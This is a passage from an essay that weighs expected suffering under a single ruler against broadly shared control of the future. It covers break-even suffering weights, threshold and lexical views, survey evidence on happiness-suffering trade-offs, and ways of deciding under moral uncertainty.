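The ruler is still better at every weight if we make neglect four times as bad under both arrangements, which may seem fairer than making it worse only under broad control. Expected suffering is then 7.60 units under the ruler and 7.66 under broad control. The change adds more expected suffering under broad control because its middling case is more likely and began with twice as much suffering.

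Other assumptions favour the ruler. Here the ruler is three times as likely as broad control to reach the best future, whereas in Forethought's model of moral diversity, a ruler drawn at random was less likely to reach a very good future than a large group of people who could trade. If the ruler's chance of the best future fell from 30% to 20%, and the middling case became 10 percentage points more likely, broad control would bring slightly more happiness and much less suffering, so it would be better however much weight suffering is given.

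The amount of suffering in the worst future is also a guess. If it were 1,000 units instead of 100, the break-even weight would fall to about 0.2. If it were 10, the ruler would be better at every weight. Nobody knows whether a given amount of energy could produce more pain than pleasure, so a tenfold error is quite possible, and it would matter far more than whether w should be 2 or 3.

### Extra weight on torment alone

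So far w has applied equally to a torture victim and a slightly miserable worker, but perhaps few people weigh suffering that way. Althaus imagines Anna, whose preferences no single weight can describe. She would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for a single flourishing hour.

Suppose someone gives extra weight only to suffering in the worst cases, and weights suffering in the middling cases equally with happiness. The break-even weight is then about 2.2. It rises to about 3.0 if the middling case under broad control contains 6 units of suffering, and to about 20 if the ruler's worst case has a 1% chance. In both of these variations, no weight applied to all suffering would have favoured broad control. Net-total weighting gives the same three break-even weights, because the worst cases are the only futures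 here with a total below zero.

Much of the dispute about a cruel ruler may therefore depend on whether torment should count for more than ordinary misery. Someone who cares about all suffering equally could prefer the ruler because voters neglect so many minds, while someone who mainly fears torture would prefer control to be widely shared.

### What lexical views imply

A lexical view, which puts all suffering first, gives the same answer as an extremely large w, except that happiness can break a tie. We only have to compare expected suffering, and even this strongest priority for suffering can favor a single ruler. Broad control is better in the main example, with 2.29 units of expected suffering against 5.65 under the ruler, but the ruler is better if the worst case has a 1% chance or if neglect under broad control causes 6 units.

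On a threshold view, like the one in Mogensen's proof, only sufficiently severe suffering takes priority. If all the suffering in the worst cases is that severe and none of it in the middling cases is, the ruler brings an average of 5 units of severe suffering and broad control brings 0.5. Broad control remains better as long as the ruler's worst case has more than a 0.5% chance, however much mild misery voters allow.

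But neglect can cause agony too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* compares chickens that spend their lives with deformed legs to a chicken that survives the cut to its throat and is boiled alive in the tank that loosens its feathers. A threshold view might give priority only to the second kind of suffering. If the ruler's worst case has a 1% chance, the total amount of severe suffering is lower under the ruler when more than about 45% of the suffering in the middling cases is severe. If the worst case has a 5% chance, broad control is better even if all the suffering in the middling cases is severe.

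Someone might instead want to minimise the chance that any extreme suffering occurs, regardless of how much. If extreme suffering occurs only in the worst cases, the chance is 5% under the ruler and 0.5% under broad control. But if every middling future also contains at least one tortured mind, the chance is 70% under the ruler and 90% under broad control. The ruler is then the better choice by this standard, even though his worst case is ten times as likely.

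The aim of minimizing the chance of any further extreme suffering is hard to defend, because one chicken boiled alive would count as much as a galaxy of torture. It is also nearly useless in practice. Slaughterhouses will probably boil another chicken alive today, so the chance is close to 100% whoever ends up in control.

We could keep the idea by setting a minimum amount of suffering, for example by minimising the chance of an s-risk. One unit on this scale is far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far, so every middling future would count as an s-risk, and the ruler would again be ahead, with a 70% chance of one against 90% under broad control. If the minimum were 10 units, only the worst cases would count, and broad control would be ahead, with a 0.5% chance against the ruler's 5%. The verdict depends on where we set the minimum, and it's hard to see why any particular amount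 should matter so much.

### What trade-offs people accept

Surveys can show whether a weight of 2.6 is unusual, though not which weight is right. The most thorough is *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In three of them, Americans imagined a world where each person was either happy or unhappy, and said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't.

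| Experiment | Happiness and suffering compared | Average share required to be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (474 people) | Falling in love and being tortured | 76% | 3.1 |
| 1b (356 people) | Best imaginable bliss and worst imaginable suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| 1b | Very mild happiness and worst imaginable suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| 1b | Best imaginable bliss and very mild unhappiness | 62% | 1.6 |
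| 1b | Very mild happiness and very mild unhappiness | 65% | 1.8 |
| 1c (278 people) | Mild happiness and mild suffering of exactly equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

Some participants in experiments 1a and 1c judged how much of each person's life would have to be happy, and gave almost the same answers.

Experiment 1c comes closest to measuring w, because its instructions ruled out a difference in intensity. Participants had to accept that an hour of the happiness followed by an hour of the suffering would feel exactly neutral overall to the people experiencing both. They still wanted about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. In the worked example, someone with a weight of 1.6 would prefer broad control only if the chance of the ruler's worst case were above about 7%.

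But answers varied widely around the average of 62%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants chose either 50% or 51%, which means they gave suffering almost no extra weight. The average can be misleading when answers vary this much. If half of a group answered 51% and the other half 99%, the average would be 75%, or three happy people per unhappy one. That is a weight of 3, even though the actual weights would be about 1 for the first half and 99 for the second.

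The answers in 1b are also hard to take literally. The scale ran from −100 for the worst suffering to +100 for the best bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Someone who weighted happiness and suffering equally and added up these numbers would require 99% of people to be happy when mild happiness had to make up for the worst suffering, and only 1% when bliss had to make up for mild unhappiness. The average answers were 82% and 62%. People were clearly responding to intensity, but most of them can't have been adding up the numbers.

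Another experiment found no asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, then asked how much better or worse it would be with one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person added. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equally good, the average was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one, each about one point from the middle.

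The wording of the first three experiments may explain the conflicting results. Stijn Bruers, one of two experts who reviewed the work for The Unjournal, pointed out that participants were asked when a world became "overall positive". People who want a clear majority of happy people before they call a world positive might also want a clear majority of unhappy people before they call it negative. Asking the question both ways would test this.

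The other reviewer doubted that the answers reflected stable moral views, because participants had to use a utilitarian framework that many may not accept. In one of the later experiments, fewer than half of participants noticed that two populations had the same total happiness.

People demand far more happiness when they would cause the suffering themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study by Caviola's team in which 172people said what ratio of happy to unhappy people a new world would need before they would press a button to create it. On average, they wanted about 100 to 1.

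Caviola and colleagues describe an even smaller pilot in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a number below 800. Some of this reluctance is probably about using one person for another's benefit, as in the story of Omelas.

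Brian Tomasik's *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare* avoided that problem by having the same person receive both the pain and the reward. In 2015 he asked 99 people how many extra years of happy, youthful life they would want in return for burning in petrol for one minute. Almost half said that no number of years would be enough. Tomasik cautions that respondents might have distrusted the genie who offered the deal or assumed that their burns would never heal, and that the large numbers among the possible answers might have pushed them towards asking for more.

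Even a clear answer to Tomasik's question would give us a weight on suffering only if we also knew how much more intense burning is than ordinary happiness. Ten years contain about 5.3 million minutes, so someone who asks for ten years wants 5.3 million happy minutes for one minute of burning. Their weight is about 5,300 if burning is 1,000 times as intense as their ordinary happiness, but only about 5 if it is a million times as intense. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that a person might answer one way at a computer at home and another way under torture.

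The number of people matters too. Caviola and colleagues also asked participants to compare civilisations of different sizes. On average, people preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. They always preferred fewer unhappy people, and more strongly as the populations grew. Their answers fit the view that each additional happy person adds less value, while each additional unhappy person counts in full. On that view, a ratio someone gives for a world of 1,000 people could be much too low for a civilisation that fills galaxies. Some participants may also have worried about overpopulation, though the question ruled out resource shortages.

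The Center for Reducing Suffering concludes that governments reflecting their citizens' views would prioritize preventing the worst futures. The way voters treat farm animals suggests they would support this only if they had to give up little.

Even a modest extra weight on suffering can imply that humanity's total wellbeing is currently negative. According to *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, this is the result of applying the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the life ratings in the World Happiness Report. Anyone who thinks the world is plainly better than nothing can take this as a reason to doubt the weight, or to doubt that people's ratings of their own lives suit this calculation.

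Althaus proposes testing whether people have a general weight on suffering by giving them about thirty dilemmas with different kinds of happiness and suffering. If the people who demand the most happiness to offset suffering in some dilemmas also demand the most in others, it makes sense to talk about a person's weight. He accepts that many respondents would make up their numbers, but thinks this is often better than making the whole decision arbitrarily.

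### Not knowing the right weight

Most of us are unsure how much suffering should count. One common proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and average over the views we find possible, weighting each by our confidence in it. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who doesn't know whether she should give her money to the most effective charity or to her family. Supporters of averaging think she should consider how strongly each moral view favours each option, as well as how likely each view is to be right.

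Suppose someone is 90% confident that w is 1, 9% confident that it is 10 and 1% confident that it is 1,000. The average is 0.9 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.8, far above the break-even weight of 2.6, so they should choose broad control. But 10 of the 11.8 comes from a view they think is almost certainly wrong. Without that view, the average would be about 1.8 and they should choose the ruler.

Critics call it fanaticism when a view we barely believe controls a decision because it claims enormous stakes (Szabo, Such and colleagues 2023, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*). The problem is worse with a lexical view, which gives suffering effectively infinite weight. Someone who gave that view a one-in-a-million chance of being right would have to act as if they were certain of it. If they also gave the same chance to the view that some kinds of bliss outweigh any amount of suffering, the average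 across the views would be undefined.

As with the views that limit the value of happiness, the average also depends on which value we hold fixed. The calculation above fixes the value of a unit of happiness. If we fix the value of suffering instead, a weight of 1,000 means that happiness matters only a thousandth as much. A unit of happiness is then worth, on average, 0.9 + 0.009 + 0.00001, or about 0.91 units of suffering. This gives an overall weight of 1.1, so a person with the same doubts should now choose the ruler.

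| How to decide | Result | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with the value of happiness fixed | w = 11.8 | Broad control |
| Average, with the value of suffering fixed | w = 1.1 | Single ruler |
| Follow the most likely view | w = 1 | Single ruler |
| Give every view stakes of the same size | 90% against 10% | Single ruler |

Following the most likely view avoids fanaticism, but the Happier Lives Institute points out that it can go wrong when we spread our confidence over many views. Suppose someone is 3% confident that w is 1 and 1% confident in each of 97 different weights above 2.6. Following the most likely view would mean choosing the ruler, even though this person is 97% confident that broad control is better.

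William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss another method, variance voting, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). It rescales each view's scores so that their spread across the options is the same for every view, which stops a view from gaining influence just because its stakes are larger. With only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by our confidence in each view. The drawback is that strong reasons count no more than weak ones. Under this method, someone who is 51% confident that w is 2.5 and 49% confident that it is 1,000 should choose the ruler, even though the ruler is better by only 0.2 units if w is 2.5 and worse by more than 3,000 if w is 1,000.

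Some philosophers would directly limit the influence of very small probabilities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that we have little reason to give up the ordinary belief that tiny chances of enormous value needn't control our choices. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, replies that fanaticism, the view that such chances should control our choices, will still dominate if we are unsure whether it is correct. This reply is persuasive only if we also handle that uncertainty by averaging across moral views, which someone who rejects fanaticism has good reason not to do.

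Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't settle the case above, because 1% is not tiny. Asking why someone thinks w might be 1,000 would be more useful. If they are counting the intensity of torture twice, they may have very little confidence in such a high weight after correcting for this.

Uncertainty about w also matters less if we can learn more about the ruler. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, the ruler is better at every weight if the chance of his worst case is below about 1.6%. If that chance is above about 9.8%, broad control is better at every weight of 1 or more. People with very different views about suffering could therefore agree on who should have power if they knew enough about the person likely to seize it.
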